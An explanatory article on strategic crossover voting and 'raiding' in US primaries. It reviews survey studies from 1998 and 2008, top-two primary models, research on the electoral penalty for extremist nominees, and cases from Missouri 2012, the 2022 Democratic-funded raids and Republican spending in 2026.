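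Crossover voting probably did not change the nominees for governor or senator. It might have changed the nominee in one of the five Assembly districts in the exit poll, where some Republicans left a close Republican primary to vote for Democrats. Alvarez and Nagler estimated that about 85% of these Republicans would otherwise have voted for the Republican runner-up. Adding their votes would have cut the winner's lead to less than two points, and a poll of that size could not show who would have won.

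### The 2008 presidential primaries

Hillygus and Treul had an advantage over the California researchers because their survey questioned the same people repeatedly, before and after they voted. It began in November 2007 with 2,714 respondents. Each time, people said whether their impression of each candidate was very or somewhat favourable, or somewhat or very unfavourable, or that they did not know enough to say.

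Hillygus and Treul used these answers to rank the candidates of both parties for each person, then compared the person's vote with their ranking from the last survey before their state's primary. Suppose someone viewed John McCain very favourably, Hillary Clinton somewhat favourably and Barack Obama somewhat unfavourably. A vote for Clinton would count as a "negative" strategic vote, because the person preferred another competitive candidate, McCain. If the same person liked Mitt Romney best and McCain second, a vote for McCain would count as a "positive" strategic vote.

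By this measure, 21% of primary voters chose someone other than their top-ranked candidate. Among those who voted for McCain, Clinton or Obama, about 10% cast positive votes and 7% cast negative ones. Another 4% had tied rankings that made the type of vote unclear. The next table converts the published figures into shares of each candidate's voters.

| Candidate | Not the voter's top-ranked candidate | Positive | Negative | Negative, with the candidate ranked last |
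|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 20% | 7.4% | 9.4% | 7.0% |
| Obama | 21% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| McCain | 25% | 16.3% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

In states that voted after McCain became the presumptive Republican nominee, negative votes rose to 14.4% of Clinton's total but were only 5.5% of Obama's. This fits the theory, since McCain's supporters no longer had a Republican presidential contest to decide.

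Supporters of trailing candidates were 12 percentage points more likely than others to vote strategically, after Hillygus and Treul allowed for differences such as age, education and party. Voting after McCain had become the presumptive nominee added six points, and living in a state with an open Democratic primary added three. "Open" includes states that admitted independents but not registered Republicans, and states that let people change party on the day. For negative votes alone, timing added seven points and open rules four, so the state of the race seems to have mattered more than the rules.

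### How favourability ratings can mislead

A four-level scale cannot give eight candidates different ratings, so many people rated several candidates the same. Hillygus and Treul counted a vote for any candidate tied for first place as sincere. Someone who had a very favourable impression of both Obama and Clinton but slightly preferred Obama could therefore vote strategically for Clinton and be counted as sincere.

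Other errors make strategic voting look more common than it was. Because most voters are sincere, a small error rate among them can easily produce more false cases than there are real ones. The 9.4% for Clinton represents about 33 of the 346 Clinton voters in the survey. If one in 20 of those 346 had carelessly rated McCain above her, that alone would account for 17 of the negative votes, or about half.

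Voters also change their minds. Of those who eventually voted for McCain, 57% ranked him first in November 2007, 74% in January 2008 and 95% in April. The January survey began on the 19th and the next one on 3 April, so the latest ranking was less than three weeks old for people who voted on Super Tuesday, 5 February, but about six weeks old for those who voted in Texas on 4 March. Some of the increase in strategic voting later in the season may therefore reflect outdated rankings.

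The definition of a negative vote also matters, because it can include sincere votes. About 37% of negative voters voted for a candidate of their own party, such as Democrats who ranked McCain first but voted for Clinton. In a closed primary, a registered Democrat who liked McCain best and Clinton second could not vote for McCain, so voting for Clinton, their favourite on the ballot paper, was sincere as defined earlier. The voters who ranked Clinton last, about 7% of her total, are better evidence of strategic voting, because they said they liked Obama more and could have voted for him on the same ballot paper.

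Hillygus and Treul checked their classification against how people voted in the general election. Those who had voted strategically for Clinton were at least as likely to vote for McCain in November as people who had sincerely supported him in the primary. In April, many of these Clinton voters already expected to vote Republican. Random errors in the ratings would be unlikely to produce this result, which suggests that many of these voters preferred McCain. It does not show whether they were raiding, hedging or choosing among the Democrats because a closed primary kept them out of the Republican contest.

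### Did the negative votes help Clinton?

Hillygus and Treul recalculated the Democratic results without the estimated negative votes. Removing 9.4% of Clinton's votes and 6.5% of Obama's shifted the national popular vote lead from her to him, along with New Mexico and Texas. When they adjusted only the states that voted after McCain became the presumptive nominee, using the higher share for Clinton, Obama again won the popular vote, as well as Texas and Indiana. Delegates rather than the popular vote decided the nomination, which Obama won without any adjustment.

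The first calculation depends on a 2.9-point difference between two shares, one estimated from 346 Clinton voters and the other from 303 Obama voters. If these were simple random samples, the margin of error for that difference would be about four points, so the survey is not enough to show that negative votes helped Clinton more than Obama over the whole season. After McCain's rivals had faded, the difference was 8.9 points, but that estimate comes from fewer people.

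### Operation Chaos

In late February 2008, about three weeks after Romney's withdrawal left McCain as the presumptive nominee, Rush Limbaugh urged Republicans to vote for Clinton. His appeal came so soon after Republicans gained an incentive to cross over that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Hillygus and Treul describe Donovan's study of exit polls from 38 primaries. More Republicans crossed over later in the season, and once McCain's nomination was clear, those who did became more likely to support Clinton than Obama. Limbaugh had urged them to do this, but crossover voting was already rising before his appeal, so his audience can at most have added to the trend.

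The survey contains one hint that conservative media played a part. Among people who cast negative votes for Clinton, 42% said they watched Fox News "quite a bit" or "a lot", compared with 22% of her sincere voters and 36% of McCain's. But that 42% is only about 14 people, and those who watched Fox News may not have listened to Limbaugh.

Only 36% of the Democrats who cast negative votes for Clinton had a favourable view of black people, compared with 56% of those who voted for her sincerely. Some of the negative voters may therefore have wanted to oppose Obama rather than help McCain.

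Trautmann (2024) examines Indiana's 2008 primary, among other cases, in *Cross-Party Voting in 21st Century Presidential Primaries* and concludes that the media often exaggerate the influence of such voting, although it can sometimes be disruptive. Democrats also tried cross-party voting in 2012, when the founder of the website Daily Kos launched "Operation Hilarity" to help the Republicans nominate a weak candidate. In Michigan's Republican primary, exit polls found that 53% of the Democrats who took part voted for Rick Santorum, the more ideologically extreme candidate, but their votes alone did not decide the contest.

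### What a direct appeal achieved in New Hampshire

A randomised experiment avoids the timing problem because voters who receive an appeal face the same contest as those who do not. In Cohen and Markovits's 2024 experiment with 83,800 undeclared voters, the appeal raised turnout in the Republican primary by 1.6 percentage points and lowered it in the Democratic primary by 0.5 points.

Turnout across the two primaries rose by 1.1 points, so on balance roughly two-thirds of the extra Republican votes came from people who would otherwise not have voted. A campaign that wants crossover votes may do better to look for people who were not planning to vote than to persuade members of the other party to skip their own primary.

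Most of the extra votes probably went to the relatively moderate Republican. The preprint of *Encouraging Crossover Voting in the 2024 Presidential Primary* estimates a net gain of 0.75 votes per ballot for the moderate. If all the other votes went to opponents, the moderate's share was 87.5%, near the middle of the 78% to 95% range in *Nudging Democrats to Cross Over*.

These estimates of support come from surveys of Democratic-leaning voters, so they may not exactly describe the people the message brought to the polls. Those voters mostly chose the Republican they feared less, as a hedger would. The experiment measures how many more people will do this when asked, but not how many would have done it anyway.

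### Open primaries and blanket primaries

Wisconsin has open primaries and no party registration. Even so, few voters plan to cross over. Polls reported in Marquette Law School's *Crossover voting is uncommon, even in Wisconsin's wide-open primaries* (2023) found these shares of each party planning to vote in the other's primary:

| Primary | Republicans | Democrats | State of the contests |
|---|---|---|---|
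| April 2016 | about 2% | about 3% | both presidential contests open |
| August 2018 | under 2% | under 2% | Democrats contesting governor, Republicans the Senate |
| April 2020 | about 5% | about 2% | only the Democratic presidential contest open |

Voters who planned to cross over tended to be moderates. Republicans who wanted to vote in the Democratic primary and Democrats who wanted to vote in the Republican one had almost the same average ideology. This suggests that most of them sincerely liked the other party's candidates.

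California's crossover rates in 1998 were several times as high as Wisconsin's, partly because blanket primary rules let voters cross over for one office while still voting in their own party's other contests. In California's pre-primary polls, only 4.3% of Republicans and 1.7% of Democrats planned to cross over for both governor and senator, close to the Wisconsin figures.

Blanket rules can also let outsiders choose a small party's nominee. In the Los Angeles sample, members of minor parties cast only 14% of the votes for minor-party candidates for governor. Most of these candidates were unopposed within their party, but in contested races, such as the Peace and Freedom Party's, voters from the large parties could have chosen the nominee without intending to raid.

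### What closed primaries leave in place

A closed primary makes hedging and raiding harder, but it does not stop voters from casting a compromise vote or abandoning a favourite who is too far behind to win the nomination. In 2008, positive strategic votes were more common than negative ones, so the votes that closed rules can prevent were the smaller group.

Voters determined to cross over can re-register, as some Colorado Democrats reportedly did in 2022. But they have to act before the deadline, give up their own party's contests and register again if they want to return. Some scholars argue that anyone who really wants to vote in a primary will find out how. Hillygus and Treul reply that the reason to cross over may appear only after the deadline. McCain's supporters could not have known in autumn 2007 that he would secure the 2008 nomination early while the Democratic contest continued.

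Closed rules also cannot keep out party members who want the other party to win. A registered Democrat who supports the Republican nominee can raid the Democratic primary without changing their registration.

### Strategic voting in a top-two primary

Top-two rules eliminate party nominations, so voters have no rival party's primary to vote in, but they can still try to influence who reaches the general election. *The Closed Primaries versus the Top-two Primary* (Amorós, Puy and Martínez, 2014) compares these rules with closed primaries in a model where each party has a moderate and an extreme candidate. The candidates decide whether to run, voters choose two finalists, and then everyone votes in the general election.

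The following example uses the model's types of voter with invented numbers.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 strong Democrats | extreme Democrat | moderate Democrat | moderate Republican | extreme Republican |
| 23 weak Democrats | moderate Democrat | extreme Democrat | moderate Republican | extreme Republican |
| 21 weak Republicans | moderate Republican | extreme Republican | moderate Democrat | extreme Democrat |
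| 22 strong Republicans | extreme Republican | moderate Republican | moderate Democrat | extreme Democrat |

The median voter is a weak Democrat, and the moderate Democrat would beat any of the other candidates head-to-head. But in a closed primary, the extreme Democrat wins the nomination by 34 to 23 and then wins the general election by 57 to 43. Strong Democrats have no reason to compromise because either Democrat would beat either Republican.

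If everyone votes sincerely in a top-two primary, the two Democrats reach the final and the moderate wins 66 to 34. Suppose four strong Democrats vote for the extreme Republican instead.

| Candidate | Sincere votes | After four strong Democrats switch |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Democrat | 34 | 30 |
| Moderate Democrat | 23 | 23 |
| Moderate Republican | 21 | 21 |
| Extreme Republican | 22 | 26 |

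The final is now between the two extremists, and the extreme Democrat wins by 57 to 43. The four voters have elected their favourite by voting for the candidate they like least. This resembles a raid, except that it targets the moderate in their own party. No single voter can undo it, but four weak Republicans could together by voting for the moderate Democrat, whom they prefer to the extreme one.

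### When the candidates also think ahead

In the model, candidates can prevent most such results by not running. The extreme Republican has a reason not to run, because that candidate prefers the moderate Democrat to the extreme one. If that candidate stays out, three candidates remain, and the other Republican cannot beat either Democrat in a final. The 66 people who prefer the moderate Democrat to the extreme one can all vote for the moderate, who reaches the final and wins.

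Amorós and colleagues find that, with up to four candidates, top-two rules almost always elect the median voter's favourite. The exceptions depend on what candidates expect to happen if everyone runs. Suppose the median voter is a "lean" Democrat, who likes the moderate Democrat best and the moderate Republican second. If the moderate Democrat shares that ranking and expects the extreme Democrat to win if everyone runs, they may withdraw. The moderate Republican then beats the extreme Democrat, although the median voter would have preferred the moderate Democrat.

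This can happen only if fewer than half the voters have the same ranking as the median voter. It also disappears if running has a cost, so candidates run only when doing so changes the result in a way they like. The median voter's favourite then always wins under top-two rules, while an extremist can still be elected under closed primaries.

With more than four candidates, a top-two primary can also shut the majority party out of the final. Suppose the 57 Democrats in the example divide equally among three Democratic candidates, with 19 votes each. The two Republicans, with 22 and 21, then take both places. Three Democrats could prevent this by all switching to the same other Democratic candidate, who would then have 22 votes and a place in the final. A crowded top-two primary therefore gives voters a new reason to abandon their favourite, but they need to agree on a replacement.

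An earlier version, *The Closed Primaries versus the Top-two Primary* (Amorós, Martínez and Puy, 2013), also considers districts where the median voter likes an extreme candidate best. Closed primaries elect that candidate, but top-two rules may elect the moderate from the same party. The paper presents this moderating effect as an advantage, even though the median voter would have preferred the extremist.

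All these strategies require voters to know which candidates are moderate. The 2014 paper cites a statewide experiment in California by Ahler and colleagues, who found that voters could not tell moderate candidates from extreme ones in the same party. As a result, moderates did no better under top-two rules. These voters would also struggle to hedge, since they would not know which of the other party's candidates they disliked least.

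## What happens in the general election after a weaker nominee is chosen

Raiding a rival party's primary is worthwhile only if the weaker nominee is sufficiently less likely to win the general election. If voters cannot tell the party's moderates from its extremists, nominating an extremist barely hurts its chances, so raiders gain little. Researchers cannot measure this effect by comparing the election results of extreme and moderate nominees, because parties tend to nominate them in different kinds of districts. An extreme Democrat is more likely to win the primary in a very Democratic district, where almost any Democrat would win in November.

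### Comparing close primaries

In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries*, Hall (2015) compared districts where an extremist narrowly beat a moderate in the primary with districts where an extremist narrowly lost to one. These districts should otherwise be much alike, so any difference in how the party does in the general election should come from the nominee. This is a regression discontinuity design.

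The study covered US House elections from 1980 to 2010, in three steps:

1. Hall scored donors by the voting records of the members of Congress they gave to, and scored primary candidates by their donors.
2. There were 504 primaries in which both leading candidates had a score. Hall kept the half in which the two were furthest apart.
3. Hall then estimated how the party's general-election result changed at the point where the extremist went from just losing the primary to just winning it.

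| Primaries used | Effect on the party's vote share | Effect on its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Only those where the top two were within ten points of each other | −12 points | −53 points |
| All of them, with a curve fitted on the margin | −10 points | −37 points |
| A range of margins set by a standard formula | −8 points | −35 points |

The estimated effects are large but imprecise. The 37-point drop in the chance of winning has a margin of error of about plus or minus 22 points. The drop was 49 points when neither party had an incumbent running, and only eight points in districts safe for the party holding the primary. The penalty to vote share more than doubled when Hall looked only at the most sharply contrasting pairs of candidates.

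The method measures the combined effect of everything that changes with the nominee, including money, experience and ideology. That is enough for a raider, who wants to know what will happen if the extremist is nominated and does not need to separate the causes.

The effect also lasted, with the party still about as far behind eight years after nominating an extremist. A successful raid can therefore win a seat for several terms, but a failed one can keep the extremist in office for several terms. Since both the possible gain and the possible loss are larger, the choice between a raid and a hedge stays much the same.

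### Which way the district's representative voted

A raider trades a chance that the rival party's moderate wins the seat for a smaller chance that its extremist does. Hall measured the result of this trade by how each district's next representative, from either party, voted in Congress. Those votes are scored on a scale that put the typical Democrat and the typical Republican about 1.07 apart in 2011–12.

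In competitive districts, nominating the more extreme Republican moved the representative's voting record 0.31 to the left on average, because a Democrat so often won instead. In safe Republican districts, it moved the record 0.13 to the right. For a voter who is to the left of every candidate and whose utility falls steadily with distance, a raid therefore helped on average in competitive districts and backfired in safe ones.

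The Democratic primaries showed the same pattern more weakly. Nominating the more extreme Democrat in a competitive district moved the record 0.11 to the right, a shift too small to distinguish from no effect.

### Has the penalty shrunk?

In 2018 Hall and the political scientist Daniel Thompson applied the method to elections from 2006 to 2014 and again found a large penalty. They have since withdrawn that finding. In *Revising ‘Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?’* (2025), they explain that another political scientist, Adam Bonica, led them to a flaw. In districts where an extremist narrowly won the primary, the party's previous presidential vote was already 6 to 12 points lower than in districts where a moderate narrowly won. This gap arose by chance and was about as large as the supposed penalty.

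After correcting for this, most of their estimates for those years lie between zero and four points. For 1980 to 2012, the corrected penalty is four or five points of vote share, about half of Hall's original figure, though some of the difference may come from the later sample including many more primaries. Hall and Thompson give no new estimate for the chance of winning. They call the design fragile and say it cannot show whether the penalty has changed in recent years, since a single decade has too few close primaries.

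Other methods suggest that moderates' advantage has fallen. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) summarises three papers, including one by Handan-Nader, Myers and Hall on state legislatures from 2000 to 2022. After close primaries, extreme nominees did two to five points worse than moderate ones, and across all contested elections the effect of ideology in 2020 was half what it had been in 2000. An earlier draft, *Polarization and State Legislative Elections* (2022), made the stronger claim in its abstract that moderates' advantage had shrunk to nearly zero.

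Canes-Wrone and Kistner studied House elections from 1980 to 2016. Incumbents benefited from moderation throughout, but the benefit to challengers declined, perhaps because voters know less about them. This makes raiding less effective, since raiders usually have to choose among challengers. A raid that unseats a moderate incumbent may still work, because the opposing party also loses the advantage of incumbency.

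The third paper, by Cutler, Hassell and Reuning, uses surveys of more than 250,000 people. Voters were more likely to turn out for their party's House candidate if they saw that candidate as more extreme, and independents showed the same pattern. The surveys measure perceived extremism, and people who follow politics closely may be more likely both to notice a candidate's ideology and to vote. But if the pattern is causal, an extremist in a district full of the party's own supporters may gain more votes than they lose, in which case a raid there would strengthen the rival party.

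### The argument over moderates

In 2025 this research became part of a dispute among Democrats about whom to nominate. A study by Bonica and colleagues suggested that moderation had little to do with electability. Split Ticket, a group of election analysts, replied in *Are Moderates More Electable?* (2025) that this contradicted eight years of its modelling. The group calculates "wins above replacement", which compares a candidate's result with what an ordinary candidate would be expected to achieve in the same seat.

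In October 2025 the New York Times argued that moderate candidates for Congress did about four points better than others. Morris (2025) objected to its methods in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*. Morris had built a measure similar to Split Ticket's. According to Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake*, moderates' advantage over the median Democrat is roughly one point by Morris's measure and four by Split Ticket's. According to Morris's newsletter, Strength In Numbers, the advantage was once large but has fallen markedly over 25 years.

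The disagreement is partly about what to hold constant. The Times had identified moderates by their endorsements from political action committees. *The New York Times' "Moderation Advantage" Is a Statistical Illusion* argues that moderates' advantage disappears after adjusting for money and incumbency. The Argument, an online magazine, used Split Ticket's scores, which adjust for both, and still found that candidates backed by moderate groups did better than those backed by progressive or far-right groups.

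To estimate what a raid can achieve, a comparison of moderate and more extreme nominees should control for incumbency, unless the raid would itself remove an incumbent, but not for fundraising. *The WAR war and the electoral benefits of running more moderate candidates* (2025) points out that if moderates win partly because they raise more money, that is still a reason to nominate them. It is also a reason for the other party to want them to lose their primaries, so an estimate that controls for fundraising would understate the raid's effect.

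The one-point and four-point figures also compare moderates with a typical member of their party. A raid would replace a moderate with a candidate more extreme than the typical member, so the relevant penalty is probably somewhat larger than either figure.

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections did not settle which kind of candidate does better in a general election. Democrats gained 41 House seats, eight Senate seats and five governorships, according to Jacobin's *Did Moderate Democrats Really Outperform the Left?* (2026). In *Democrats are divided over what midterm victory means*, Cameron (2026) writes that very different candidates had similar success, which let both wings of the party claim the result.

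*Moderates Made Democratic Majorities*, a memo from the centre-left advocacy group Third Way, compares Democratic candidates' margins. Moderates who won Senate races in states Trump had carried ran five points ahead of the party's House candidates in the same states. Three candidates further to the left ran behind the House candidates in their states: Abdul El-Sayed by two points in Michigan, Peggy Flanagan by three in Minnesota and Troy Jackson by ten in Maine. The moderates improved on Kamala Harris's 2024 margin by 21 points, and the other three improved on it by five.

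Jacobin, a socialist magazine, disputes comparisons that estimate an ordinary Democrat's result by adding the same number of points to Harris's vote share everywhere. This method assumes that a Democrat can gain as much where Harris already had 80% as where she had 20%. It might be fairer to assume that an ordinary Democrat wins over the same share of people who didn't vote for Harris everywhere.

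This objection is sound but explains only a little of the gap in these states. If a candidate persuades 15% of the voters who did not back Harris, that adds 9 points of vote share where Harris had 40% and 7.5 where she had 50%. The difference is 1.5 points of vote share, or 3 points in the margin, while Third Way's gap is 16 points. The comparison with House candidates avoids the problem, but it covers only three contests, and without Maine the average shortfall is only 2.5 points. Maine has just two House districts, so its House vote depends heavily on who ran in them.

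In Michigan, El-Sayed won the nomination and then the seat, although Haley Stevens's supporters had warned about his electability. If his politics lost him two points, that did not change who took office. Nobody can say how Stevens would have done in the general election.

### One competitive seat and one safe seat

As shown earlier, a voter who values the rival party's moderate, M, at 0.4 should raid for its extremist, E, only if that would cut the rival party's chance of winning by more than 40%. The next table applies this threshold to the measured penalties. With M as nominee, the rival party's expected vote share is 50% in the competitive seat and 62% in the safe seat. Assuming that the actual vote varies around these figures with a standard deviation of six points, M wins the competitive seat 50% of the time and the safe seat 98% of the time.

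| Penalty for nominating E | Competitive seat: rival party's chance with E | Raider's gain or loss | Safe seat: rival party's chance with E | Raider's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 37% | −0.07 | 95% | −0.37 |
| 5 points | 20% | +0.10 | 88% | −0.29 |
| 10 points | 5% | +0.25 | 63% | −0.04 |

The two-point and five-point penalties are the low and high ends of the range for state legislatures. Five points is also the top of Hall and Thompson's corrected range for the House, and the ten-point penalty is Hall's original middle estimate.

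In the safe seat, raiding leaves the voter worse off at every penalty in the table, so the voter should hedge. In the competitive seat, raiding helps the voter if the penalty is more than about 3.1 points, which is within the range researchers now dispute. A voter there should raid if they believe the older House estimates, but vote for M if they believe the penalty has almost vanished.

The 3.1-point threshold depends on how predictable the election is and how much the voter values M. If the standard deviation were three points instead of six, a penalty of 1.6 points would be enough, because a small loss of votes would decide more elections. A voter who valued M at only 0.1 would roughly break even in the safe seat with a five-point penalty.

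A party organisation may see no difference between M and E, since either would give the rival party the seat. Even a small penalty would then be enough for it to prefer the weaker nominee. Party officials can therefore have good reason to spend money on raids that would be a mistake for many of the party's own voters.

### Missouri in 2012

Senator Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, was running for re-election in Missouri, which was moving towards the Republicans. Three Republicans had a serious chance of facing her, and polls that summer showed her trailing. Her campaign spent about $1.7 million on advertisements that called one of them, Representative Todd Akin, too conservative for Missouri, a message meant to attract Republican primary voters. McCaskill described the plan in Politico in 2015.

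Akin won the primary with 36% of the vote, ahead of his nearest rival's 30%. Less than two weeks later he said in a television interview that women's bodies could prevent pregnancy after "legitimate rape", and leading Republicans asked him to withdraw. McCaskill beat him by 16 points, while the Republican Mitt Romney won the state by nine points in the presidential election.

This is the best-known success of its kind, but the remark that did most to defeat Akin came after the primary. McCaskill's campaign may have been right that he was prone to such mistakes, but it could not have known that he would make one so damaging. On the same day, Missouri's Democratic governor, Jay Nixon, won re-election by 12 points against a more conventional Republican, so a Democrat could win statewide that year without facing Akin.

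### Six nominees in 2022

In 2022 Democratic campaigns and their allies spent money in some Republican primaries, usually on advertisements stressing how conservative a candidate was or how close to Donald Trump. In New Hampshire's Senate primary they attacked the more moderate candidate instead. Six of the candidates they helped won nominations, and all six lost in November.

| Contest | Republican nominee | Democratic winner | Winner's margin | Biden's margin there in 2020 |
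|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania governor | Doug Mastriano | Josh Shapiro | 15 | 1 |
| Illinois governor | Darren Bailey | J. B. Pritzker | 13 | 17 |
| Maryland governor | Dan Cox | Wes Moore | 32 | 33 |
| New Hampshire senator | Don Bolduc | Maggie Hassan | 9 | 7 |
| New Hampshire, 2nd House district | Robert Burns | Ann Kuster | 12 | about 9 |
| Michigan, 3rd House district | John Gibbs | Hillary Scholten | 13 | about 9 |

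Democrats did well in these contests given that the national vote moved about seven points towards the Republicans between Biden's victory in 2020 and the House elections of 2022. Subtracting seven points from Biden's margins gives a rough forecast for each contest, and Democrats beat these forecasts by ten points on average.

Democrats also beat the forecast in Colorado, where their raids had failed. Democratic groups tried to help Ron Hanks win the Republican nomination for senator and Greg Lopez the nomination for governor, but both lost to less extreme candidates. Democrats then won the Senate race by 15 points and the governor's race by 19, about eight and 13 points better than forecast. In California's 22nd House district, Representative David Valadao, the Republican whom Democrats had opposed, survived the primary and kept his seat by three points.

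The Michigan contest shows the risk of a raid for voters who care about more than which party wins. Gibbs had narrowly beaten Representative Peter Meijer, one of ten House Republicans who voted to impeach Trump in 2021. For Democrats who thought Meijer much better than Gibbs, nominating Gibbs raised the chance of electing a Democrat but risked putting the worse Republican in office. The Democrat won, so they avoided that outcome.

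### Republican spending in 2026

In 2026, Republican groups did the same in Democratic primaries. Axios reported in June that three little-known groups with progressive-sounding names were supporting more left-wing or scandal-hit candidates in important House districts (quoted in Political Wire, *GOP Sparks Fury with Meddling in Democratic Primaries*, 2026).

A week later, Conservative Americans PAC told Punchbowl News that it had funded two such groups, Lead Left PAC and Real Change PAC, according to Raw Story's *GOP group comes clean after getting busted 'meddling' in Dem primary elections* (2026), which relays Punchbowl's account. The PAC spent $4.4 million in May on primaries in several states, and its preferred candidates won nominations in Nebraska and Maine. Punchbowl said it was unclear how much the money had affected the results. The PAC's spokeswoman said that Republicans were only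 doing what Democrats had done to them for over a decade.

The most prominent target was Wisconsin's primary for governor. Republicans expected to nominate Tom Tiffany, a conservative member of the House, in a closely divided state. Politico reported that Republican groups spent millions of dollars on advertisements supporting Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist in the state legislature. Raw Story's *Republican election meddling has crashed into a brick wall* (2026) summarises the reasoning, as explained by Steve Benen of MS NOW, that a campaign about Hong's views and old social media posts would draw attention away from Tiffany's views.

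David Crowley, a moderate who had dropped out of the primary and then re-entered it, narrowly beat Hong. CBS News' *In upset, moderate David Crowley defeats democratic socialist Francesca Hong* (2026) called the result unexpected. Crowley beat Tiffany in November, according to CBS News' *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany* (2026).

Benen took Hong's defeat as a sign that Democratic voters had caught on to the tactic. They may have, and party members who recognise a raid have reason to unite against it. But many things can decide a close primary, and Scripps News' *Moderate Democrat David Crowley defeats progressive rival in Wisconsin governor primary* (2026) also describes Crowley's win as narrow. A small shift in votes for any reason would have reversed the result.

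The Downballot, an election newsletter, tracked the Democratic primaries in which Republicans tried to help a particular candidate. By mid-August it had listed five successes and 11 failures. A "success" meant that the candidate won the nomination, so the Democrat may still have won in November.

The size of the Democratic victory suggests that raids were a poor bet that year. If a national swing raised the rival party's expected vote in the competitive seat from 50% to 56%, and nominating E still carried a five-point penalty, the party would have an 84% chance of winning with M and a 57% chance with E. Nominating E would cut its chance by only a third, and the value of the raid would fall from +0.10 to −0.06.

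### Supposedly weak nominees who won

Raids and similar efforts have also ended with the "weak" candidate in office.

In 1966, aides to California's Democratic governor, Pat Brown, thought the actor Ronald Reagan would be easier to beat than George Christopher, a moderate former mayor of San Francisco. They helped a newspaper columnist revive an old story about Christopher's conviction for breaking milk-pricing rules. Reagan won the Republican primary by about two to one, and would probably have won it without their help. He then beat Brown by 15 points.

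Experienced professionals in Hillary Clinton's campaign also underestimated Donald Trump, who went on to win the 2016 election. A campaign memo from April 2015, later published by WikiLeaks, listed him among the "Pied Piper" candidates whom the campaign wanted the press to take seriously, in the hope of pulling the Republican field to the right. There is no good evidence that the memo affected the primaries.

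In Ohio's 2024 Senate race, a group with ties to national Democrats paid for advertisements that stressed Bernie Moreno's closeness to Trump shortly before the Republican primary. Moreno comfortably beat his main opponent, the more moderate Matt Dolan, and went on to defeat the Democratic incumbent, Sherrod Brown, by just under four points. Moreno may still have been the easier opponent, since Trump carried Ohio by 11 points the same day. If so, the Democrats were right about which candidate was weaker but still ended up with a senator further from their views than Dolan.

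Every raid risks the weaker nominee, E, winning the general election. In the competitive seat with a five-point penalty, E wins one election in five, even though raiding is the right choice there.

### Why six wins out of six prove little

Parties spend money on raids where their own candidate has a good chance and the rival party has an extremist who might be nominated. Biden had carried all six places in the 2022 table. If Democrats had an 80% chance in each contest against any Republican, and the results were independent, they would win all six about 26% of the time without any help from the raids. With a 90% chance in each, they would win all six more than half the time.

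A national swing moves the results together, so an unbroken run of victories or defeats is more likely than it would be if the races were independent. Sherrod Brown lost Ohio's Senate race in 2024 and won in 2026, a far better year for his party. If a party began raiding in a good year, raiding would seem to work even if the swing produced the wins.

Some of the money also went to candidates who would have won their primaries regardless. Mastriano was already leading in Pennsylvania when Shapiro's campaign began to advertise, and Bailey won the Illinois primary by more than 40 points. Their defeats in November are some evidence of how weak nominees fare, but little evidence of what the spending achieved.

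Measuring the effect of a weaker nominee requires comparing the general election with the one that would have followed a different primary result. That second election never happens. Scholten didn't run against Meijer in 2022, McCaskill didn't run against one of Akin's rivals in 2012, and Tiffany didn't run against Hong in 2026. Close primaries come nearest to supplying the comparison, and Gibbs's win and Hong's defeat were both narrow, but a useful estimate would need many more such cases. Hall and Thompson had 234 primaries from 2006 to 2014, and even in that sample the extremists were, by chance, in worse districts.
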